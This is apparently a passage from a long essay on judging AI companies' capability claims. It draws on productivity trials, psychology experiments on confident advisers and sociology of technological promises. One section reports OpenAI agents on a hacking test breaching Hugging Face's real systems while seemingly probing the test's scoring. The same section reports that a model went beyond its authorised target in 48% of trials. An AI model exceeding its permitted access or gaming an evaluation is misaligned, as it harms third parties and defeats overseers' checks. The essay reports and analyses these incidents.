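Companies also make capability claims when they warn that a model is dangerous. Outsiders can test whether such a warning is true, regardless of whether it also serves as marketing.

OpenAI set a precedent in February 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs of English, because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It said it was not sure this was the right decision, and it then released larger versions in stages. Researchers at Cornell University asked readers how credible they found the text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so by then OpenAI had little reason to hold the full model back. Two computer science graduates had also built their own copy by August. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence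 of misuse so far.

Newspapers often reported OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 as a claim that the model was "too dangerous to release", and the warning was exaggerated if that is what it meant. OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading, since machine-written spam and fake articles became common once better models arrived. Nobody can tell whether delaying GPT-2's release prevented any harm.

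Anthropic gave a more specific warning in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview. It said it was limiting access to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested this with a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, and did so in three of ten attempts.

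Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, assuming each attempt had the same chance of success. The simulated network also had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the announcement overblown. He objected, among other things, that Anthropic had tested the model on the Firefox browser without one of the browser's main protections. That objection was a good reason to doubt that the model could break into every browser, but it did not apply to the Institute's result, which came from a different test by a different organisation.

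Stronger evidence came by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The breach refutes the general objection that AI attacks work only in simulations, but it does not confirm what Anthropic said about Mythos, because the agents used OpenAI's models.

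OpenAI afterwards built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible hacking task will go beyond its authorised target. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The 48% figure is believable because it embarrasses the company, but the 0% needs more checking because OpenAI designed the test, ran it and used the result to promote the new model. A model that does well on a test based on one incident may also still misbehave in situations the test doesn't cover.

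### How much faster AI makes people work

Amodei's forecast was about the share of code that AI writes, but such figures do not measure how much time anyone saves. In 2025 METR tested directly whether AI saves time, in a randomised trial published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on large projects they knew well, and METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI tools.

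The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had cut it by 20%. The economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked to predict the result were further off, expecting AI to save nearly 40% of the time.

The gap between belief and measurement is the most useful finding for judging company claims, because many of those claims rest on asking staff how much time they save. The slowdown is less certain. METR's 95% confidence interval ranged from tasks taking 2% longer to 39% longer, and the study covered a small group of experts working on familiar code, where they had the least to learn from AI.

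METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they stayed away or held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. AI appeared to cut the time tasks took by 18% among programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% among new recruits, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger because of the missing tasks, and began to redesign the experiment. The size of the effect was uncertain, but the results no longer suggested that AI slowed programmers down.

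In September 2026, Anthropic made the larger claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" suggests more independence than Anthropic's definition, under which people still supervise the work. Anthropic also used its own models to rate Claude's contribution, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise.

In its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research. This is compatible with the 26% figure. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. Anthropic's own report contradicts the idea that "leads a quarter of our research" means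 AI progress has become several times faster.

### Underclaiming

Critics of hype can mislead people too. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, a language-technology researcher at New York University who later joined Anthropic, argued that his colleagues often made AI systems look worse than they were. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment in which programs that answered questions about a passage failed when somebody added an irrelevant sentence. Researchers kept citing this as a weakness of current systems after newer models had largely overcome it.

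Bowman thought that understating what models can do would cost researchers their credibility once the public used the systems and found that they worked. He also worried that it would leave people unprepared for the harm capable systems can do. By his argument, critics should name the model they tested, say when they tested it, and check whether a better one has since appeared, though this does not excuse exaggerating what models can do.

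By this standard, anyone who quotes METR's 19% slowdown as if it described AI in late 2026 is underclaiming, because the programmers used tools from early 2025. Quoting Epoch's 3% without mentioning the solutions published since is also underclaiming. Negative results about AI go out of date much faster than most scientific findings, and the researchers who produce them usually acknowledge this more clearly than people who cite them do.

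### What testers need from the companies

Nearly all of these tests depended on the companies' cooperation. Epoch could include Astra on 1 September only because Epoch had a pre-launch version. OpenAI had not yet published a price, so Epoch used the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about half Astra's eventual price. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 therefore ran to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected the score by counting only solutions that had cost $300 or less at the real price, which removed the disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture. But they could not correct for the effect of the wrong budget shown to Astra while it worked.

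Outside testers can also have access to a model without being able to see its reasoning. With the Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next but cannot read it. ARC Prize can therefore confirm the score but cannot say exactly what information the model carried forward.

Some testers also rely on the companies for money. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath problems, including the Tier 4 set on which it announced that Astra scored 98%. Epoch AI also sells access to programs that check answers to a separate collection of unsolved problems, and it discloses that OpenAI is so far the only buyer. OpenAI's launch announcement quotes praise from staff at both Epoch and ARC Prize. None of this shows that either group favoured the company, and both published unflattering figures, 3% and 62.7%, in the same week as the launch. But a tester that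 expects to need early access again has a reason to avoid offending the company that grants it.

Government testers are more independent but don't necessarily have more access. The UK institute examines models before release by agreement with the companies, which choose what to share and when. Anyone can repeat Epoch's test on a commercially available model for about $20,000. But OpenAI does not sell the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts, so nobody outside the company can find out how often it fails unless OpenAI lets them try it.

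## Experiments and surveys on how audiences judge confident and alarming speakers

Most people who hear the head of an AI company predict human-level AI will never read an independent test of the company's models. They have to judge the prediction partly by the speaker, especially by how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge.

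Trusting confident speakers more is often sensible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that when advisers express the confidence they really feel, the surer ones are often more accurate. But many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is right. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe evidence that some advisers deliberately overstate their certainty because they expect to gain from it or to lose by admitting doubt.

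### Hiring the overconfident adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The overconfident adviser always predicted the same direction but was about 15 percentage points more confident, saying 80%, for example, when the moderate adviser said 65%. Both were right about the direction of 18 of the 24 stocks. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser.

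In the third experiment, the overconfident adviser's manner also affected how many correct calls the students thought he had made, although both advisers had made the same number. This is stronger evidence for the heuristic than the hiring preference, which may only show that students like a decisive adviser.

The students had some reason to prefer the more confident adviser. As Sah and colleagues observe, when a stock goes up, an adviser who said 80% looks better than one who said 65%, and this happened with 18 of the 24 stocks. Suppose the moderate adviser's confidence was always 75%, matching that rate, and the confident adviser's was always 90%. Their Brier scores would be 0.19 and 0.21, which slightly favours the moderate adviser. To prefer the moderate adviser, a student would have had to notice that the confident adviser's six misses were bad enough to outweigh 18 better-looking successes.

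### Competition between advisers

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) found that advisers were more overconfident when they competed to sell their advice than when each was paired with a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both markets, and this helped them sell their advice.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces a press account of what appears to be the same research. Buyers had to guess people's weights. Before paying for advice, they could see how confident each adviser was but not what weight the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when buyers could only accept or refuse one adviser's advice. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had already been wrong,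 but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

Heads of AI companies compete for investors, staff and attention, so the market with several sellers resembles their situation more closely. But investors can usually question these leaders and read their arguments, while buyers in the game had little besides stated confidence and past results by which to judge sellers.

### Witnesses caught in an error

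Confidence can also make speakers less credible when they turn out to be wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which college students judged witnesses who were either sure or unsure of their testimony. In one case, described by the British Psychological Society, the witnesses testified about a car accident, and participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses were wrong about what they had been doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure witness more credible.

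The students seem to have used the error to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence. A witness who is sure of one false claim may be equally sure of others, whereas one who was hesitant about the mistake had signalled that it might be wrong. In a follow-up by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, participants chose between two opposing witnesses to an accident. Confidence and accuracy alone did not explain whom they believed, because they also considered whether a witness had been justified in believing what turned out to be false. By that standard, an AI leader who missed a deadline could keep an audience's trust by showing that the forecast had been reasonable when he made it.

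People need to concentrate to judge whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, a set of four experiments from 2011, compared adults with children aged five and six. In the set-up, as described in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a study of preschoolers, two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, while the other was confident when right and unsure when wrong. Both then gave further testimony confidently, and participants decided whom to believe. Adults chose the witness whose confidence had matched the facts, but children chose the one who had always been confident. Adults who had to carry out a second task while listening also chose the always-confident witness. This may affect how people judge AI leaders, since many hear interviews with them while doing something else.

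### When checking is free, impossible or costly

In Price and Stone's experiments, people preferred the overconfident adviser, but in the witness experiments they turned against the overconfident witness. Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how easily participants could see who had been right. They tested this by varying advisers' confidence and accuracy independently.

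In the first of two studies, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-length picture. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, usually by 20 to 40 pounds, and participants learned the true weight after each answer. For the last five, the advice was always right, but the adviser gave no confidence level and participants did not learn the true weights.

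Participants gave accurate advisers an average rating of 4.00 if they were confident and 3.67 if they were unsure. As with the witnesses, inaccurate advisers were rated lower if they were confident (2.23) than if they were unsure (2.84). If the groups were of equal size, this second gap is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

Participants were less severe in how they used the advice. On the last five photographs, they moved 84% of the way from their own first estimate to that of an adviser who had been right, and 54% of the way to that of one who had been wrong five times running. The adviser's earlier confidence made no clear difference. Continuing to listen was not unreasonable, because participants believed that the adviser had a better view than they did. People may likewise keep following the head of an AI company after several failed forecasts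 because he has seen models that they have not.

The second study had 377 participants and only five photographs. Some participants learned for free how accurate their adviser had been, some could give up a lottery ticket to find out, and some learned nothing. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice on average.

| Feedback on the adviser | Participants | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
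|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 120 | 72% | 63% |
| None | 131 | 93% | 60% |
| One lottery ticket each time | 126 | 77% | 54% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. Ratings followed a similar pattern. With free feedback, participants rated confident advisers slightly lower than unsure ones (3.40 against 3.62), because they gave such low ratings to the confident advisers who were wrong. Without feedback, they rated confident advisers higher (3.54 against 3.20), a difference of about half a standard deviation, and could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones.

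This is good evidence that confident advisers have an advantage when nobody can check, but the evidence that their advantage is larger when checking has a price than when it is free is weaker. The advantage grew from 9 percentage points with free feedback to 23 when feedback cost a ticket, but a rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that sampling error alone could produce an increase of that size.

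Of the participants with an unsure adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. The first group bought it an average of 1.58 times out of a possible five, and the second 0.63 times. Declining may have been a sound decision, because the price was high when nobody could earn more than two tickets on a photograph, but both groups faced the same price. Participants therefore checked confident advisers less often, including advisers who were wrong every time.

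These results partly explain the earlier disagreement. The witness experiments gave participants one plain error to consider. Price and Stone's students did get feedback, but they had to work out the advisers' records from many stocks, made no predictions of their own, and apparently had no money at stake. Sah and colleagues add that the two stock advisers differed by only 15 percentage points, compared with 65 in the weight experiments, so the students may not have noticed any overconfidence. If so, a leader who says 90% when the evidence supports 75% may gain influence without being penalised for it.

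### Overconfident people who keep their standing

*A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies. Three of them found that overconfident people gained higher status, meaning more respect and influence, in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. However, other members of those groups were unlikely to discover how able these people really were.

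Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore therefore ran three further studies, published in 2013, in which group members learned who had been overconfident. The researchers expected that the overconfident members might lose the status they had gained. When they compared these members with others, they found that the group still viewed the overconfident members positively, and that the benefits of overconfidence outweighed any penalty.

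Kennedy's participants had clear feedback, so feedback alone can't easily explain why this finding differs from the witness experiments. The way people express confidence seems to matter too. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, compared confidence put into words with confidence shown by manner. In one experiment, described in The Ladders' *study reveals the trick to expressing confidence*, participants judged possible partners for a task from either text messages or video. The confident candidates on video spoke loudly and calmly and kept eye contact, while the unconfident ones seemed anxious and distracted.

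Participants at first preferred the confident candidates, whether they read messages or watched videos. After learning that both the confident and unconfident candidates had performed poorly, those who had read the messages ranked the confident candidates below the unconfident ones, but those who had watched the videos still ranked them higher.

A likely reason is that a written claim of ability can turn out to be false, while a steady voice contains no claim to check. Group members also see much more of each other's manner than of each other's written predictions, which may be why the overconfident people in Kennedy's study escaped punishment. Amodei's forecast about 90% of code exposed him to correction, which a confident stage appearance would not have done. If audiences punish only explicit errors, leaders have a reason to avoid the dates and numbers that outsiders need to judge them.

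### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

Leaders might defend overclaiming by saying that the public will not listen to anyone who admits doubt. Gaertig and Simmons tested a version of this idea in 2018, in eleven studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

Participants disliked advisers who said they were "not sure", but did not mind those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another. Given a direct choice between certain and uncertain advice, they more often picked the adviser who gave uncertain advice. Someone can therefore say "I have studied this closely, and I put the chance at 30%" and sound both confident and honest. Listeners seem to distinguish the speaker's competence from uncertainty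 about the world.

This removes much of the excuse for false certainty, although the studies did not include rivals forcefully arguing the opposite. It also seems to fit how the public receives extinction warnings. Leaders who put the probability of extinction at 10% or 20% do not appear to attract less attention than those who are certain of doom, but this is only an impression, because the speakers differ in many other ways.

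Listeners also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation allowed a high degree of certainty. A reflective listener might accept a confident forecast of tomorrow's sunrise but doubt the expertise of someone equally confident about a share price, since an expert would know how hard share prices are to predict.

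In Price and Stone's third experiment, by contrast, students who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, were more likely to prefer the overconfident adviser. Both results may be right, because people who enjoy hard problems don't necessarily stop to question their first impressions. Together, the results suggest that being clever or curious about AI does little to stop people from being swayed by a speaker who sounds sure.

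### Headlines about the end of the world

Unlike advice about weights or stocks, warnings about AI can frighten people, and some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in 2025 with three online experiments involving 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

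Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then reported how worried they were about various dangers. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read.

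The experiments included over ten thousand people, so they would probably have detected any sizeable distraction among ordinary readers. They are weaker evidence about institutions. A reader can worry about two dangers at once, but a legislature has time for a limited number of hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both preventing extinction and studying biased hiring software. Critics who say that extinction talk distracts governments or donors could still be right. The experiments may also miss the effect of hearing such warnings for years, as the public has, because participants read only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards.

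Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not the speaker, so their results do not show whether people believe a warning more when it comes from a company that sells the technology. Some readers might take it as an admission against the company's interest, and others as criti-hype, a boast in the form of a warning. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen groups the same warning, attributed to a company head, a university scientist or a regulator, and asking how dangerous AI is and how capable the company's products are. If the company's warning raised ratings of its products more than ratings of AI's danger, it would be working mainly as an advertisement.

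### What trust surveys measure

Surveys show that many people doubt AI companies will behave responsibly. The Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year, how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among the public, 59% answered "not too much" or "none", as did 55% of the experts.

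Gallup and Bentley University asked about 3,000 American adults in May 2025 how much they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Only 31% said "some" or "a lot", up from 21% in 2023. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, while Pew's also covers developing AI. Neither question mentions particular leaders. Both surveys took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

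People can distrust AI companies in this way without thinking that they exaggerate. Someone who believes the extinction warnings has good reason to say that companies are not developing AI responsibly, and someone who thinks the warnings are marketing has a different reason to give the same answer. The survey counts them together, although they would disagree about most of this subject.

Even a survey question about honesty could not show whether people distrust the claims that are false. Suppose a company head makes ten claims, four of them false. One listener doubts exactly those four, and another doubts four at random. Both would report the same general level of trust, although only the first can tell true claims from false ones. A rise in trust like the one Gallup reported could mean that companies had become more reliable, or that people had grown used to the technology.

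To separate these, researchers would have to ask people about individual claims and wait for the outcomes. They could ask participants to give a probability for each of fifty dated predictions by AI leaders, then check whether participants had been more sceptical of the predictions that failed. Panels of the public answered similar questions in the forecasting studies described earlier, but they were not told which leader had made each prediction. Showing the leader's name to half the participants would also reveal how much it changes their estimates and whether it makes them more accurate.

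### Forecasts that take years to resolve

Participants in the weight experiments could see an adviser fail five times in one sitting. A company head who makes one year-end forecast each January would need five years to fail as often, and much of the audience would have changed by then. The leader's failures are also less clear, because someone who predicted AGI can dispute the definition or say the forecast assumed more funding, while an adviser whose estimate is 30 pounds off can't dispute the error. Sah and colleagues make the same point about politicians and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, conditional and distant to assess.

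Most forecasts about AI therefore resemble the experiments in which feedback was missing or took effort to get. Anyone can look up some of the record, such as what Musk promised about robotaxis, but that takes effort, and people in the experiments checked less when the adviser sounded sure. Journalists could make checking easier by printing a leader's earlier forecasts beside each new one. Forecasts of extinction will never get feedback, and the results suggest that confidence in them would be rewarded whether or not it was justified.

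These results may not apply directly to leaders of AI and existential-risk organisations. Nearly all the participants in the weight experiments were students, who read a single line of advice from one adviser, with no critics to contradict it. It is also easy to believe that a stranger weighs 150 pounds, and confidence may not help in the same way with a claim that sounds absurd. A critic of the Singularity Institute argued in 2010 that incredible claims harm a cause, objecting to the size of the claims as well as their certainty. The adviser experiments varied only certainty, so they cannot test that argument.

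Slow feedback affects speakers as well as listeners. According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, extensive practice with immediate and unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but people seldom get such feedback. Weather forecasters do, because they find out the next day whether it rained. Police officers often never learn which suspects lied to them, yet they become more confident with experience that they can detect lies. Someone who has forecast the arrival of AGI for twenty years is in much the same position, and may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

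## Field studies of the pressures to overstate

The advisers in those experiments risked little more than a poor rating. The head of an AI company or a research charity has salaries to pay, and may have raised the money for them by making a bold claim two years earlier. Sociologists have studied such claims in the field since the early 1990s by reading old documents and interviewing people who made the promises, funded the promised work or carried it out.

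### How promises become obligations

Van Lente argues in *Promising technology* (1993) that promises about a technology become requirements that people have to meet. One of his cases is the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

Suppose a laboratory raises $100 million by promising a household robot within three years. It hires 200 people, and its investors turn the promise into milestones, such as folding laundry by the end of the second year. After three years the robot can fold shirts but do little else. If the head of the laboratory says "we were too optimistic", 200 people may lose their jobs. If he says that the shirts prove the method works and the full robot is two years away, he may raise another $300 million and hire 400 more people, which will make a mistake even harder to admit. He never has to lie, because the robot is improving.

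Belief in a promise can also help make it true. Investors who believed that larger language models would keep improving paid for the chips used to improve them. *Democracy versus innovation* (Pesch, 2019) points out that when a technology fails, its promoters can blame a lack of money, too many laws or a society that was not ready. These excuses are sometimes correct, but outsiders can rarely check them, because nobody can observe how the project would have gone with twice the budget.

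Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend looking "at" the future instead of "into" it, which means asking what a prediction does for people today. They studied the transplanting of animal organs into people, a field whose prospects had changed greatly, and found that people use predictions to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty". Patients might reject animal tissue because it was too different from their own, or catch animal diseases because it was too similar. The study drew on documents going back two decades or more, interviews with researchers, surgeons and policymakers, and discussions with members of the public.

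Sociologists note that people tend to revise their memory of old expectations to fit what happened later, which is a good reason to score leaders on what they wrote at the time. They also describe a conflict for innovators, who need inflated promises to attract support for a new field, though those promises can later ruin its reputation. However, sociologists usually study fields that are already famous for their promises, so their work explains how exaggeration happens better than it shows how common it is.

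### The certainty trough

The people who make the boldest claims for a technology are often not the ones who build it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles and asked how knowing a technology closely affects confidence in it. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues that people at a middle distance from the work have the fewest doubts, while those closest to it and those furthest from it have more. He thus rejects the obvious view that insiders trust a technology most and ignorant people fear it.

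Engineers who produce the accuracy figures have some doubts about them, because they know which assumptions went into the tests. Doubt is lowest, forming the trough, among managers and officers who rely on the figures and are committed to the programme. It is highest among the programme's opponents and supporters of rival weapons.

The announcement about ten Erdős problems fits this pattern, since the mathematician who first described the work was nearly accurate and an OpenAI vice-president then repeated the description inaccurately. The heads of AI companies are hard to place. Amodei did research for years, but someone who runs a large company learns most of what he knows about its models from other people's summaries, so he may move into the trough as the company grows.

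Myanna Lahsen observed climate modellers at work, and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists around them, to test whether a model's builders see its flaws better than its users do. She had trouble separating builders from users because many sites contribute to one model, but she found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. AI researchers also spend all day using the systems they build, so their closeness to those systems may not protect them from overconfidence.

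The trough also concerns doubts about what a technology does now, and forecasts may follow a different pattern. Among the predictions Armstrong sorted by occupation, AGI researchers expected AGI much sooner than other AI researchers did.

### The theory of deep hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies the sociology of expectations to AGI. He distinguishes ordinary hype, which follows a breakthrough or a product and often ends in disappointment, from deep hype, which consists of promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. In his account, investors can go on believing these promises because they are "nearly impossible to verify in the present".

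His evidence comes from AGI leaders' statements and documents, including blog posts, interviews and testimony to the US Senate. He sorts the uncertainty in them into nine kinds. Four concern the technology itself, namely what AGI means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics.

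He argues that vagueness on these points benefits investors and companies. For example, he cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profits of at least $100 billion. Altman has said that the world would go on mostly as before after AGI, but also that the price of many goods would eventually fall dramatically. Another of Altman's ventures, Worldcoin, offers an identity and payment system for a world full of AI, so he is selling both AI and a remedy for problems it creates.

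Belsunces Gonçalves describes the vagueness well but does not establish what causes it. He gives no rule for choosing the statements, and he discloses that ChatGPT helped him find some of his material, so a reader cannot tell how many counterexamples he passed over. He says that shifting dates often reflect funding cycles, but does not compare the dates with funding rounds. His own example of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, fits this claim poorly, because Legg gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028 in a 2011 interview and still gave the same date in 2023. A better test would be to list every forecast by a fixed group of leaders and check whether the predicted wait gets shorter just before they raise money.

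The theory is also hard to refute. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks near dates create urgency and distant ones avoid accountability, so any date counts as deep hype. He calls AGI technically unfeasible in one passage and controversial in others, but it can be called a fiction only if it is unfeasible. He also says an open letter calling for a pause in AI development came six days after a Senate hearing in May 2023, but the letter had appeared in March. The mistake is small, but he uses the sequence to explain a wave of alarming news coverage.

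### How a community sustains a belief

The other main field study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), examines how the community of people who warn about AI develops and maintains itself. Many of its members come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many also accept longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field's direction.

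Ahmed and colleagues examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They used the idea of an epistemic culture, the shared habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to accept. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, in which making friends, finding work and forming beliefs support one another. Its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives its ideas lasting influence.

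They illustrate this with an imaginary student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides on a career reducing the dangers of AI. She then builds language models at a company and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. She never has to accept anything against her judgment, but nearly everyone she asks for advice already holds the same view.

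*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which describes its study as an ethnography, notes that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation. It also mentions a risk of "monoculture", in which everybody shares the same assumptions and nobody notices an error in them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers who built their own intellectual world left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

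Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out parallel communities, such as the AI ethics researchers who study present harms, so their work cannot show whether people in AI safety trust their friends more than other academics do. It appeared in a special issue of *First Monday*. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors think that wealthy industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. The account is therefore likely to be critical, though that does not make it wrong.

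Explaining how people came to believe something also does not show whether it is true. For example, medical students learn that smoking causes cancer from teachers they trust, and that belief is true.

### Status, selection and borrowed opinions

Movements give people reasons to overstate even when no money is involved. The forum post *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that effective altruists and rationalists reward "lone genius" technical work more than building organisations. If so, a newcomer gains more standing from a striking original argument than from agreeing with the usual estimate. The post adds that these cultures also reward rigour and moral scruples, which should discourage overstatement. Nobody seems to have measured which pressure is stronger.

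Founders have another reason to resist lower estimates of the danger. If the problem turns out to be small, their life's work matters less, and they get less credit for having seen it first.

People also choose whether to join a movement, which can bias surveys of its members. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with people in the field, acknowledges that everyone interviewed was "at least somewhat bought into" the idea that AI threatens human survival. Suppose that 10,000 students hear the argument, and that 8,000 put the chance of catastrophe at 1% while 2,000 put it at 20%. Their average is 4.8%. If one in a hundred of the calmer students and one in ten of the worried ones go to work on AI safety, the field gains 80 calmer recruits and 200 worried ones. A survey of these recruits would find an average of about 14.6%, three times the students' average, although nobody had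 changed their mind. A survey of members of a group of AI sceptics would be biased the other way.

Deference can then make a group's agreement look stronger than it is. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how sensible people can all copy an early mistake. Suppose people judge an argument one after another. Each studies it alone and reaches the right verdict two times in three, then hears the earlier verdicts before announcing one. When the evidence is evenly balanced, each person goes with their own judgment.

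If the first two people agree, the third should join them even if she privately disagrees, because two verdicts outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so their announcements add no information. The first two are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join. If 101 people voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

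Deferring to someone else's opinion also distorts averages. Suppose a respected leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and four colleagues, judging independently, would each say 10%. The average would be 18%. If each colleague instead defers halfway to the leader and says 30%, an outsider who polls all five gets an average of 34%. The leader's opinion now has 60% of the weight instead of 20%, because the outsider counts it once directly and partly again in each colleague's answer. Deferring to an unusually calm leader would pull the average down in the same way.

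Garfinkel suspected that something like this had happened with Yudkowsky's estimates, though nobody has measured it. Asking people for their own figure before they discuss the question, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament did, only reduces the problem, because many participants had read the same authors for years.

### What people knew about Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most celebrated donor in effective altruism until FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he had founded, went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's Future Fund, run by Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's 2016 investigation of MIRI, gave large grants to longtermist causes, including AI safety. As Ahmed and colleagues describe, many of these grants went to people and organisations that spread the movement's ideas about AI. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

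A few of Sam Bankman-Fried's colleagues knew that his trading firm, Alameda Research, was using FTX customers' money, and three of them later pleaded guilty. Others had left Alameda in 2018, unhappy with how he handled risk and treated people. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the effective altruism movement, including the philosopher William MacAskill, in the months after they left. Those who gave the warnings had not foreseen a fraud on this scale. Most people who received his grants probably never heard of the warnings.

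Bankman-Fried described his attitude to risk publicly. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he said he was willing to play it repeatedly. The chance that anything would be left after ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

His standing may have grown partly through deference. Someone offered a grant could take Beckstead's involvement as a sign that others had checked the donor, and each person who accepted money made the next more comfortable accepting it. But the movement's culture cannot be the whole explanation, because professional investors with no interest in effective altruism also trusted him, including the venture capital firm Sequoia, which lost more than $200 million.

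This shows that a community known for careful reasoning could misjudge a person, and that most of those who relied on him did not hear the doubts that a few people had. A donor who hears that everyone in a field trusts its leader should therefore ask how many of them have checked anything themselves. None of this is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### The case that doom is marketing

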